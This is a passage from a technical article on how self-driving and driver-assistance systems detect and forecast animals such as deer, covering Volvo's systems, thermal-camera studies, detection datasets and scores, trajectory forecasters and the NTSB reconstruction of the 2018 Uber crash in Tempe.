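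Better sensors would make almost no difference when a parked car completely hides a dog that then runs into the road. Suppose the dog starts 1.5 m from the path of a car travelling at 40 km/h and runs towards it at 5 m/s. The dog reaches the car's path in 0.3 seconds, and the car moves 3.3 m in that time.

Small animals can also be hidden from view close to the car. For example, if a camera is behind the windscreen, 1.4 m above the road and 1.8 m behind the front edge of a bonnet that is 0.9 m high, the bonnet hides the first 3.2 m of road in front of the car. A cat 25 cm tall disappears once it is within 2.3 m. Sensors in the bumper can cover that area, but they may not cover the space under the car. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi operated by Cruise, and the robotaxi then dragged her about 6 m. Riggs told Popular Science that there was no camera underneath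 and that nobody had thought of the possibility. A cat can also walk under a stopped car, as one did before a robotaxi killed it in San Francisco in 2025.

Software can partly make up for this by storing the last known positions of animals. If a sensor tracked a cat to the front wheel and no sensor has detected it leaving, the software can treat the cat as still there. It can't do this for a cat that no sensor detected.

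### Volvo's large-animal detection

For about a decade, Volvo has sold cars that brake for large animals. It developed this feature mainly because of moose, which are tall enough to land on the bonnet and windscreen when a car hits them. According to Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals*, Sweden had just over 47,000 crashes with wild animals in 2010, about 7,000 of them with moose. Engineers started from Volvo's pedestrian-braking system and planned to combine a radar with an infrared camera. They wanted the system to work at normal speeds on rural highways. To collect data, they drove slowly through a safari park in the evening and filmed moose, red deer and fallow deer that they had attracted with food.

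Volvo Cars said at the launch of the S90 saloon that the car's City Safety system could detect large animals "night or day", but its instructions for owners are much more cautious. According to Volvo's *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, the system needs a clear side view of the animal. It can miss animals that are partly hidden, facing towards or away from the car, running, or low in contrast against the background. It doesn't detect small animals such as dogs and cats, and in the dark it depends on the headlights.

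A deer grazing side-on to the car fits these limits, but one that bolts across the road or freezes in the lane facing the headlights doesn't, and those are two of the most dangerous things a deer can do.

Volvo Cars' *City Safety limitations* gives a speed reduction for large animals of less than 15 km/h, available when the car is travelling at over 70 km/h. Slowing from 90 to 75 km/h would remove about 31% of the car's kinetic energy but usually wouldn't prevent the collision. Darkness or poor visibility can also turn off the warnings for large animals. The camera in this version sits behind the windscreen, so it can't be a thermal camera.

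### The kangaroo problem

Kangaroos are smaller than moose and move less predictably. In 2015 Volvo sent a team to film them in the Australian Capital Territory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*. After 18 months of study, Volvo still didn't have a reliable way to detect them.

David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC News (2017) that a kangaroo looked farther away in mid-air and then closer when it landed. ABC News explained that the cars used the ground as a reference point.

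On a flat road, the closer an object is, the lower in the image it touches the ground. Software can therefore calculate the distance d from the angle between the horizon and the object's feet, which is roughly H/d for a camera at height H. If the feet are at height h above the road, the angle shrinks to (H − h)/d, and software that assumes they are on the ground calculates a distance of dH/(H − h). For a camera 1.3 m high and a kangaroo 40 m away with its feet 0.5 m off the ground, the calculated distance is 65 m. The estimate drops back to 40 m when the kangaroo lands about a third of a second later.

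For a car at 90 km/h, the time to collision would appear to be 2.6 seconds at the top of the hop, when the actual time was 1.6 seconds. Software that brakes at two seconds would not yet brake. When the animal landed, the sudden 25 m drop in estimated distance would also look like an animal rushing towards the car at an impossible speed, and a tracking program might discard the measurement as an error.

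Volvo's system had a radar, which measures distance directly and should have prevented the mistake. Neither account explains why it didn't. The radar echo from a kangaroo may have been too weak, or the software may have failed to match the echo with the animal in the camera image. Pickett also said that even recognizing a kangaroo was difficult, because its shape changes so much between sitting, standing and hopping.

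In 2017 Volvo expected to find a technical solution, according to Just Auto, but it doesn't seem to have published test results showing that it did. ANCAP's *Volvo EX90* (2025), a rating by Australia's car safety assessment body, lists automatic braking for cars, vulnerable road users, junctions, reversing and head-on crashes, but not for animals. The car may still be able to brake for animals, since ANCAP's list may leave that feature out.

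In August 2026 Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert, which lets one car warn others about an animal on or near the road ahead. The company plans to offer it on three models in Europe, the US and Canada. The announcement doesn't mention Australia.

### A thermal system that warns other cars

Puppala and colleagues built a similar warning system around a thermal camera. Over four days in April 2025, they drove slowly around a neighbourhood in Mars Hill, North Carolina, mostly at dawn and dusk, and recorded about 40,000 thermal images. They labeled the deer in 12,037 of them and used 9,118 to train YOLOv8s, a small, fast neural network for detecting objects. They used another 2,009 to monitor the training and the remaining 910 for the final test.

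The network's AP was 98.8 when a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. With stricter overlap requirements included, the score was 77.6. The test may have been easy, because all the images came from one neighbourhood over four days. The researchers also don't say whether pictures of the same encounter appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the network may have been tested on pictures nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

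The results were lower in a field test on a return visit to Mars Hill. The last column below shows how long a car at 90 km/h would take to cover the longest distance in each row.

| Distance to deer | Accuracy in field test | Time left at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 m | 87–98% | 0.2 s |
| 6–15 m | 83–88% | 0.6 s |
| 15–21 m | 70–83% | 0.9 s |
| 24–30 m | 65–75% | 1.2 s |
| Over 30 m | Variable | – |

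The paper also claims over 95% accuracy within 12 m in clear, mild weather, which is hard to reconcile with the second row.

In the study, night, fog and light rain made almost no difference. Above 32 °C, accuracy fell to 75–80%, and heated rocks beside the road helped raise false positives to 8–12%. But the training images were taken at 7–18 °C, and the paper doesn't describe a separate trial in hot weather, so it is unclear where the hot-weather figures come from. The lack of hot days in the training data may also explain some of the fall in accuracy.

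The researchers put the total delay from image to warning at under 100 milliseconds, but their figures for the separate stages add up to between 83 and 110 milliseconds, with a maximum of 160. The computer processed 21–25 images a second with a 30 cm cable, but only 5–7 with a 6 m cable. At five images a second, the gap between images is 200 milliseconds, longer than the total delay they claim.

Range is a much bigger problem than delay. At 90 km/h a car covers 30 m in 1.2 seconds, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking would reach a deer 30 m away before slowing at all. That driver could stop in time only at speeds up to about 45 km/h. A car that braked by itself after a tenth of a second could stop in time from about 70 km/h.

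The warnings may be more useful to other cars. When the system detects a deer, it can broadcast the position to vehicles and roadside receivers up to about 1 km away, a distance a car covers in 40 seconds at 90 km/h. The researchers report that 98% of messages arrived. But the deer may have left by the time the next car gets there, and on quiet rural roads there may be no other car within range. In the tests, the system sent messages even when its confidence in a detection was low, so the results don't show how often real warnings would be false. The researchers also didn't test whether drivers slowed down, how well a sharper camera would work, or whether the network could detect any animal other than deer.

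### Cameras alone or several sensors

Companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla uses only cameras for Full Self-Driving, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch". Waymo, which runs robotaxis, combines cameras with radar and lidar.

Cameras provide most of the detail that software needs to classify an animal. The usual argument for using cameras alone is that people drive with their eyes, so a good enough network should be able to drive with cameras. But people are bad at spotting deer at night, so a car that only matched human vision would still hit many of them. A camera-only car could do better than people by reacting faster and never looking away.

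The Tesla collision could support either side, depending on its cause. If the network had trained on too few deer, more examples could fix the problem without a new sensor. If the deer barely stood out from the asphalt, more training would help less, but lidar would still have returned points from the deer. Software can brake for those points without identifying the animal. Riggs and Mitra accepted in 2024 that cameras alone might one day be enough for full autonomy, but thought camera-only designs lacked lidar's precision.

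Adding a sensor doesn't help much if the software doesn't use its readings. Volvo's system has a radar, yet it misses an animal when part of the body is hidden from the camera. A radar or lidar helps most when its readings can trigger the brakes even when the camera has detected nothing. That will also cause more false positives, particularly with radar.

There is little recent evidence about detecting animals at night. In the 2025 deer study, Puppala and colleagues report that conventional cameras achieved less than 60% accuracy at night, which supports adding a thermal camera but not lidar. However, they don't describe the visible-light camera, its software or the lighting. They also cite a study in which thermal images scored 97.9 in bad weather and visible-light images only 19.6. The gap is so wide that the visible-light detector may have had little suitable training. Teledyne FLIR, which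 sells thermal cameras, claims that adding one improved automatic braking at night, according to Tires & Parts, but an independent test would be more convincing.

Proponents of camera-only driving don't seem to have published a comparable test with animals in 2025 or 2026. They argue mostly from the general progress of neural networks, which is real but doesn't show how far away a camera can detect a deer on an unlit road.

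Another sensor helps most beyond the reach of the headlights. A deer there may barely show up in a visible-light image, so even a better network would have little information to use, but a thermal camera can still record the deer's heat. Where the headlights show the deer clearly, recognizing it depends less on the extra sensor and more on the quality of the classifier.

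## Classifying an animal: labels, training data and detector scores

A detector can only assign an object a class from the list its developers gave it. For each candidate object in the sensor readings, it computes a score between 0 and 1 for every class. If the highest score is above a threshold, the detector outputs the object with that class. Otherwise it usually outputs nothing.

A deer may get the right label if the detector's list of classes includes "animal". If it doesn't, the result depends on how the detector scores the classes. Some detectors make the scores for all classes, including "background", add up to 1, so a deer that doesn't look like background has to be labelled as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else on the list. Other detectors score each class separately, so a deer can score low on all of them. Most detectors discard a low-scoring object as background, but a car's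 software can also keep it as an unknown object.

Missing labels can also train a network to ignore deer. If a deer in the training recordings isn't labeled, the training program counts any detection of it as a mistake and adjusts the network to score that shape lower, as it does for background such as trees.

### How a threshold drops a deer

The scores in this table are made up. The imaginary detector has an "animal" class and scores each class separately.

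| Object | Animal | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Output at threshold 0.30 | Output at threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, side-on, 40 m | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Animal | Animal |
| Deer, side-on, 80 m | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Nothing | Animal |
| Deer, front-on, 40 m | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.02 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Mailbox, 40 m | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Nothing | Animal |

The detector classifies the deer at 80 m correctly, since "animal" is the deer's highest score, but the higher threshold drops it. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 brings the deer back, but the detector then also reports the mailbox as an animal. Because the mailbox has a higher "animal" score than the distant deer, no threshold can keep the deer and drop the mailbox.

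Waiting for a better view helps, but the car gets closer to the animal in the meantime. If a car travelling at 90 km/h is 80 m from a deer and waits one second, the detector's score for the deer will probably rise, but the car will then be only 55 m away and needs about 70 m to stop.

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) notes that detectors give rare classes lower scores on average than common ones, which causes problems during non-maximum suppression. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one object, and this step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the rest. If it compares boxes across classes, it keeps the "pedestrian" box for the front-on deer (0.38) and deletes the "animal" box (0.26). Peri and colleagues compare boxes only within a class, so later software can consider both.

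Developers can also rescale the scores of a rare class, for example by dividing the network's raw output for that class by a constant before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. With a constant of 2, the distant deer's score rises from 0.24 to 0.36, but the mailbox's rises from 0.27 to 0.38. Rescaling makes scores easier to compare between classes, but only a better network or better sensor readings can change the order of two candidates within the same class.

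### What the public datasets label

Carmakers and robotaxi companies rarely publish their label lists, so research datasets give the clearest view of what developers label. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of classes in several of these datasets. A dataset often has labels for more classes than its benchmark evaluates, because some classes have too few examples.

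| Dataset | Classes labeled | Classes scored | Label a deer would get | Animals scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | Animal | None |
| ONCE | 5 | 3 | None | None |
| Waymo Open (3D boxes) | 4 | 3 | None | None |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | Animal | Dogs |

Wilson and colleagues count all four Waymo classes as scored, but the usual benchmark covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, not signs. Waymo has also published pixel-by-pixel labels for some of its images, and these include birds and ground animals. The Zenseact Open Dataset, which a Swedish company recorded across Europe, also has a general "animal" class.

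The "animal" label in nuScenes covers animals from rats and birds to deer. Only about 800 of the dataset's roughly 1.2 million boxes have this label. Since nuScenes labels two moments per second, 800 boxes are equivalent to one animal being in view for less than seven minutes.

Argoverse 2 is the only dataset in the table that separates dogs from other animals. Each of its 26 scored classes, including "dog", has at least 6,000 boxes. "Animal" is one of the four classes with too few boxes to score, so any deer in the recordings do not affect a detector's results.

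The 6,000 dog boxes may come from very few dogs. Argoverse 2 labels ten moments per second in 15-second recordings, so a dog in view throughout gets 150 boxes, and 40 such dogs would produce 6,000. The dataset puts 70% of its recordings into training and 15% into validation, the part that researchers use to compare detectors. That would leave about 28 dogs to learn from and six to test on. There would be more dogs if some were in view for less time, or if the dataset has more than the minimum of 6,000 boxes.

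The recordings also come from the wrong places for deer. Argo AI, the company behind Argoverse 2, recorded them in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, and its researchers hand-picked crowded scenes. Wilson and colleagues warn that training data from one city may not suit another, since motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit. The difference in deer numbers between central Miami and a wooded road in Michigan must be at least as large.

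Argoverse 2 labels objects only if they are within 5 m of an area where a car could drive. A deer 3 m from the lane would get a label, but one at the edge of the trees, 15 m away, would not. About 14% of the boxes in Argoverse 2 are more than 75 m from the car, compared with under 1% in nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo Open. A detector trained on those three datasets gets almost no labeled examples of any kind at the distance where a car at 90 km/h has to start braking.

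### Dog scores on Argoverse 2

Some of the few recent scores for an animal on a standard driving benchmark are for the dog class in Argoverse 2. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a new lidar detector on this class and lists the results of older detectors.

Their detector divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels, each 10 cm wide and 25 cm high on this dataset. Most voxels are empty, because few lidar points land on any one object. Many recent detectors process only the voxels that contain points, so a dog with ten points fills at most ten voxels. Liu and colleagues add a step that spreads information from filled voxels to their empty neighbors before the main network runs. On Waymo's data, this raised the average number of voxels on labeled objects from 2,616 to 10,705 per scan. A second version also refines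 the details within each small region.

The table shows AP on the validation set for both versions and some of the older detectors.

| Detector | Dog | Pedestrian | Regular vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 3.9 | 46.5 | 67.6 |
| VoxelNeXt | 14.4 | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| SAFDNet | 26.1 | 70.7 | 78.5 |
| HEDNet | 30.7 | 67.6 | 78.2 |
| LION | 31.4 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| New detector, spreading and refining | 29.7 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
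| New detector, spreading only | 33.7 | 75.9 | 79.0 |

The best dog score is less than half the pedestrian score from the same detector. Scores have risen a lot since CenterPoint (2021), but some of the gain probably comes from better training. When Peri and colleagues trained CenterPoint on several combined lidar scans and showed it rare classes more often, its average AP on rare Argoverse 2 classes within 50 m rose from 14.1 to 30.2.

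The differences between the best detectors are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues built both versions on LION. On dogs, the version without refinement scored 2.3 points higher than LION, and the version that refines details scored 1.7 points lower. They argue that refining details helps with small objects that change shape, and it did raise the pedestrian score on ONCE from 51.0 to 54.2, but dogs are also small and change shape. If the validation set contains only a few dozen dogs, the 4-point gap between the two versions could be chance.

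On Argoverse 2, the version that also refines details took 0.32 seconds per scan on a single graphics card, compared with 0.185 seconds for LION. A car at 90 km/h travels 8 m in 0.32 seconds. Faster hardware or a simpler network could reduce the processing time.

A detector's score on dogs is weak evidence of how well it detects deer, and could be too low or too high a guide. A deer is much larger than most dogs, so more lidar points land on it at the same distance, which should make it easier to detect. But dogs in cities are often on a lead, and a network can learn to look for a small shape beside a pedestrian. Peri and colleagues make a similar point about strollers, which usually have an adult behind them, so a car that detects the adult will often avoid the stroller as well. A deer on a verge usually has no person near it, so the network can't use a pedestrian as a clue, and the car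 won't avoid the deer by avoiding a pedestrian.

Large objects can also score poorly. The best detector scored only 7.5 on the Argoverse 2 class "large vehicle", far below its score for dogs. Large vehicles return plenty of points, so the score is probably low because the detector confuses them with trucks and buses, which have their own classes. A detector with separate classes for deer, horses and large dogs could similarly confuse a deer with one of the other animals.

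### Sharing what a network learns between classes

Researchers who study "long-tailed" detection try to raise detectors' scores on rare classes without collecting more examples of them. Peri and colleagues began this work for 3D detection in 2022, using 18 classes from nuScenes. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) continues it and now includes comparisons with detectors from 2025 and 2026. The rare classes include children, strollers, police officers and debris, but not animals, even though nuScenes labels them, so the results apply to animals only by analogy.

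One method gives each object three labels. A child is labeled "child", "pedestrian" and "object", and the network learns a separate score for each label. This is meant to help the network recognize rare classes by using what it has learned about related common ones. A deer could be labeled "deer", "animal" and "object".

This raised CenterPoint's average AP only slightly, from 3.5 to 4.3 on rare classes and from 76.4 to 77.1 on common ones. Peri and colleagues discard the broad labels after training because their benchmark scores only the narrow ones, but the broad labels could be more useful on the road. If the deer at 80 m in the made-up table had an "object" score of 0.71, the car could keep it as an unknown object even though "animal" scored only 0.24.

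They also argue that detecting a child but classifying it as an adult is better than missing the child. This also applies to a deer misclassified as a pedestrian, since the car will probably slow down, but it applies less to a deer misclassified as a mailbox, since the car will predict that it will stay still.

To reflect this, they designed a more lenient version of AP, which ignores some confusions between related classes instead of counting them as false positives. For one detector, the AP for children rose from 5.3 to 15.2 under the lenient rule. However, the rule doesn't fully match the argument. When a detector labels a child as an adult, the error no longer lowers the adult score, but the child still counts as missed in the child score.

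### Letting the camera name what lidar finds

A much larger improvement came from combining lidar with a camera. Ma and colleagues report that CenterPoint found about 89% of the labeled objects in nuScenes when any class name counted as correct. However, it was bad at classifying rare objects and produced many false positives.

Ma and colleagues therefore ran a separate detector on the camera images and matched its boxes with the lidar boxes. If the two detectors disagree about the class, the software uses the camera's label and the lidar's position. If they agree, it combines their scores. Suppose 5% of candidates are animals, and each detector gives a candidate a 30% chance of being one. Both detectors' scores are well above 5%, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. The relative weight for "animal" is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.05 = 1.8, and for "not an animal" it is 0.7 × 0.7 /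 0.95 = 0.52. The combined probability is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.52), or 78%.

This calculation is valid only if the two detectors' errors are independent. Often they aren't, because a bush that hides half a deer from the camera usually hides it from the lidar too.

With the best camera detector, the average AP was 29.2 on rare classes and 80.7 on common ones. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines the two sensors inside one network, scored 9.2 on rare classes and 79.8 on common ones. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the true labels, the score on rare classes rose to 73.6. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the camera detector missing or misclassifying objects.

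If only the lidar detects an object, the software multiplies the score by 0.4, so a deer's score of 0.5 would fall to 0.2. If only the camera detects an object, the software deletes the detection. That works in nuScenes, where the lidar detector rarely misses an object, but a distant deer might return only a few lidar points. A car that used this method could therefore delete its camera's correct detection of a deer.

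Average AP across all 18 classes also fell with distance, from 61.5 for objects 10–20 m away to 39.3 for those 20–30 m away. A car travelling at 90 km/h needs much more than 30 m to stop.

Scores varied a lot between rare classes. The best combination scored 45.4 on strollers, which all look fairly similar, but 11.4 on debris, which can be almost anything. An "animal" class that mixes pigeons with deer might score more like debris. If so, it would be better to split animals into a few groups of similar size and shape, as long as each group has enough examples.

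### Detecting objects without naming them

Some methods don't need an animal class. Anomaly detection looks for objects that differ from everything in the training data. One approach flags an object when all its class scores are low. Another compares the network's internal description of the object, a long list of numbers, with those of training examples and flags the object if none is close.

Both approaches fail when the network is confidently wrong. A score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" looks normal even if the object is a deer seen from the front. Both can also raise many false alarms because a car classifies so many objects. Argoverse 2 averages 75 labeled objects per lidar scan, with ten scans per second, which amounts to 750 classifications a second. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them would raise a false alarm about every 13 seconds. Requiring several flags in a row would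 remove many of these alarms but delay the response to a real deer.

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into cells and predicts which ones are filled, with or without classifying what fills them. If the cells are 40 cm across, a deer standing side-on fills about a dozen, which is enough to show that something is there. A cat fills only one or two, so the network could miss it by getting a single cell wrong.

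An occupancy network still needs training data, but nobody has to label deer as deer. Developers can use lidar recordings to work out which cells were filled, often combining scans from several moments to get more points. This works well for walls and parked cars, but a moving animal can smear across several cells unless someone has marked its position in each scan. Animals may therefore again get poorer training data than other objects.

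The software also can't decide when to brake from filled cells alone, because tall grass and plastic bags fill cells too. A car that braked for everything would be unusable, so the software needs another way to identify which filled cells matter.

### Asking for a deer by name

Open-vocabulary detectors take their classes from text, so developers don't have to label deer in driving data first. They train the network on huge numbers of captioned images so that it represents a picture and the words for it in similar ways. To find deer, the software converts the word "deer" into one of these representations and looks for regions of the camera image that match.

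This could suit animals better than many other rare objects, because the internet has a huge number of deer photographs. Ordinary image datasets are less reliable. COCO, a widely used one, has 80 classes, including ten animals, but no deer.

Ma and colleagues included GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, among the camera detectors they combined with lidar. It scored 26.0 on rare classes, slightly below the 29.2 of Co-DINO, a detector with a fixed list of classes. FOMO-3D, a 2025 detector that also uses large pretrained image models, scored 27.6. These are some of the best results on rare classes, but they don't show how well an open-vocabulary detector recognizes a class without labeled road examples. Ma and colleagues trained GroundingDINO further on driving images, and all the classes they tested had labels.

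A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text. It might describe a deer as standing on the right-hand verge and facing the road, which is more detail than a class label provides. The largest models are slow, though, and a car at 90 km/h has only a few seconds to react. A smaller model could run faster but might be less accurate.

The photographs these models learn from are also very different from what a car's camera records. People usually photograph deer in daylight, with the animal large and near the middle of the picture. A deer that appears as a dark shape 55 pixels wide on a verge may not match the word "deer" very well. No public driving benchmark seems to score deer as a separate class, so it is hard to check how much this difference matters.

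### Whether any obstacle will do

If a deer is standing in the lane, the car should brake, just as it should for a cow or a fallen tree. It doesn't need to recognize the deer to do this, because occupancy prediction or a general "object" class can locate solid objects. Some engineers would say that the car never needs to recognize a deer, because it should avoid hitting anything solid.

The argument is much weaker for a deer that is still on the verge. A mailbox 3 m from the lane will stay there and a deer may not, but an occupancy network that gives no classes shows both as a few filled cells. If the car slows down for both, it will drive very slowly on any road with mailboxes, but if it slows down for neither, it will have very little time to react when a deer runs out.

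Once the object moves, tracking helps because the software can measure its speed without knowing what it is. But a deer running at 10 m/s covers those 3 m in 0.3 seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes just over 2 seconds. The class is most useful before the animal moves, when there is no speed to measure.

This is why forecasting software usually depends on the class. In the forecasting part of Argoverse 2, a model receives each object's category, past positions, direction and speed. Wilson and colleagues list pets among the things whose movement a self-driving car should forecast, but the five moving types in their benchmark are vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A deer has to be labeled as one of these or as an unknown object, and the choice affects where the software expects it to go.

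The class can be fairly broad. Distinguishing a large animal from a mailbox on the verge improves a movement forecast a lot, but distinguishing a red deer from a fallow deer probably helps much less. Dogs are worth separating from deer, since a dog on a lead will usually stay with its owner.

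## Predicting where an animal will move

Forecasting software passes its predictions to planning software, which rules out any path for the car that could end in a collision, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues. Most recent forecasters are neural networks trained on recordings of traffic.

Autoware, an open-source package of self-driving software, includes a typical network for predicting movement. For each object, the network takes in up to 48 past positions, the movements of other road users nearby (up to 50 objects in all) and a map of the lanes within 100 m of the car. It outputs six possible paths of 80 steps each and a score for how likely each path is. If the steps are a tenth of a second apart, as in many driving recordings, the network predicts eight seconds of movement from just under five seconds of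 past movement.

The network needs to predict several paths because an animal's past movement doesn't determine where it will go next. A single average path would be useless for a deer that could run either left or right, because the two directions would cancel out and the network would predict that the deer will stand still.

By default, Autoware discards any path with a score below 0.15, which could include the most important one, a deer's path into the road. In Pakula's South Carolina experiment, deer entered the road in 11% of encounters. A forecaster that had learned this rate perfectly would give a path into the road a score of about 0.11, so the planner would never receive it. At the Ohio rate of 37%, Autoware would keep a single crossing path, but it would discard all three if the network split that probability among three slightly different crossing paths at about 0.12 each.

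### Habits that deer don't share

Forecasters work well for people and vehicles because traffic follows regular patterns. Autoware has a second forecaster that uses hand-written rules, and Autoware's *map_based_prediction* lists the patterns those rules rely on. The forecaster predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow their lane or move into the next one. It predicts that pedestrians will walk in a straight line, and near a crossing it adds a path to the far side. It treats every object's velocity as constant because it has no acceleration measurements.

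A neural network learns similar habits from its training recordings, along with others such as stopping at red lights. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that traffic rules reduce the number of paths forecasters have to consider, although drivers sometimes break the rules.

Deer cross roads at any point and ignore signals. They may also stand still for minutes and then reach a full run within a couple of seconds, so their recent speed is a poor guide to their next speed. Rahimpour and colleagues, who developed a deer forecaster, add that deer make more sudden movements than pedestrians and don't follow established paths.

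The lane map could even make a deer's forecast worse, if the network has learned that moving objects near a road usually travel along it. Some researchers count it as a success when a forecaster rarely predicts that a vehicle will leave the road. For example, *Lanelet2 for nuScenes* (Naumann, 2023) reports an off-road rate of 0.00 for paths built from a lane map. That is good for cars, but deer spend most of their time off the road. A map of woods and fences would probably be more useful, since some of the Ohio deer crossed the road with a fence behind them.

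The usual scores would also hide the problem, because many benchmarks count only the predicted path closest to the actual one. Six paths fanning out from a deer in all directions would usually include a fairly good one, but they wouldn't help the planner predict whether the deer was about to cross.

### The objects that forecasters cover

Like Argoverse 2, the other main forecasting datasets don't require predictions of how animals will move. Waymo's motion dataset covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the nuScenes forecasting benchmark covers only vehicles. A network that does well on all three may never have had to predict a deer's path.

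Open-source software has the same gap, though not always because it lacks an "animal" class. Autoware's modules pass on an object's class in a standard message. This message has separate codes for "animal" and "unknown", according to *ObjectClassification* from ROS, a set of open-source tools for building robots. If a radar classifies an object as an animal, Autoware's radar software keeps that label by default.

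By default, the neural forecaster publishes forecasts only for vehicles, large vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A developer could add "unknown" to the list, but the module's table of classes has no entry for "animal". The module therefore publishes no forecast for a deer that the detector correctly classifies as an animal, but it does publish one for a deer that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian.

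The planner still receives the points that sensors recorded on obstacles, and Autoware's design documents count every moving object as an obstacle that the car must stop for or steer around. But those points give only the deer's current position.

Autoware's rule-based forecaster has no stated rule for animals or unknown objects. Since it assumes constant velocity for everything, it probably predicts that a running deer will continue in a straight line and a standing one will stay still.

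Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, has several predictors. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, it uses a "free move" predictor for obstacles that don't have to stay in a lane, which would presumably include a deer on the verge. (They also write in their survey that Autoware has no integrated prediction module, but Autoware's documentation describes the two above.) A newer open-source project, WATonomous' *Prediction Module*, handles only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

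Companies reveal less about their own software. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says the leading companies' networks predict the behaviour of cyclists, pedestrians and road vehicles. That list doesn't include animals, but private systems may still predict their movement. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Tesla's forecaster as an end-to-end network that learns from Tesla customers' cars, and such a network wouldn't need an "animal" class to predict how an animal will move.

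### How a changing label erased a pedestrian's movement

A forecaster can have trouble with an object that doesn't fit its classes, even when the sensors detect the object early. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed how the software had classified her and predicted her path.

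The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h and was more than 100 m away, easily far enough to stop. The software predicted an object's movement from the typical goals of its class and from its earlier positions. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. Whenever an object's class changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. An object in the class "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

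| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
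| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road, but nearly every time the software changed her classification, it went back to treating her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB blames a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's limits on emergency braking and an operator who was looking at her phone also contributed to the crash.

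A deer could cause the same failure more easily than a person could. If the software has no "animal" class, it may classify a deer as a pedestrian from the front but match it to no class from the side, so the classification could change each time the deer turned.

A forecaster that loses a deer's past positions needs time to estimate its speed again, even if it starts collecting new positions at once. If the sensors measure the deer's position ten times a second with a random error of about 10 cm, a speed calculated from two consecutive measurements has a typical error of 1.4 m/s. That is about walking pace, so the software can't distinguish a walking deer from a standing one. Ten measurements reduce the error to about 0.1 m/s, but collecting them takes 0.9 seconds, and a car at 90 km/h travels 22 m in that time.

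Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through the new version and found that it classified the woman correctly at about 88 m and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version included other changes, the result doesn't show how much difference keeping the earlier positions made.

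Autoware's neural forecaster deletes the history of any object that is missing from an update, such as a deer that has gone behind a bush. The tracking software that runs before the forecaster can fill short gaps by keeping an object on its list of tracked objects when a detector misses it.

### Ford's forecaster for deer at night

*FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues, 2023) describes what seems to be the only published forecaster built specifically for deer. It uses a thermal camera in the grille of a pickup truck. The team, most of them at Ford, recorded deer at night in rural Michigan and labeled 26,127 images with 77,291 boxes, or about three deer per image. The camera took 30 images a second, so if the team labeled every image, the dataset is less than 15 minutes of footage.

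The system first uses one network to detect deer in each image and sort them into high and low risk. The network was trained on labels that people assigned based on each deer's pose, movement and distance from the road or the truck. The system forecasts movement only for high-risk deer, which saves computing time and should reduce false warnings. A deer wrongly rated as low-risk gets no forecast, but the system repeats the process continuously, so it can correct the mistake if the deer comes closer or starts to move. On 6,000 test images, the detector and risk filter achieved an average precision (AP) of 95.

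The forecaster then uses three streams of information from the previous two seconds:

- the positions of the box around the deer, which give its average speed and heading
- the movement of individual pixels inside the box, which can pick up a leg or head moving before the whole animal does
- the whole scene, including the road and anything that might stop the deer from crossing

A separate neural network condenses each stream, and another combines the results and predicts where the box will be in future images.

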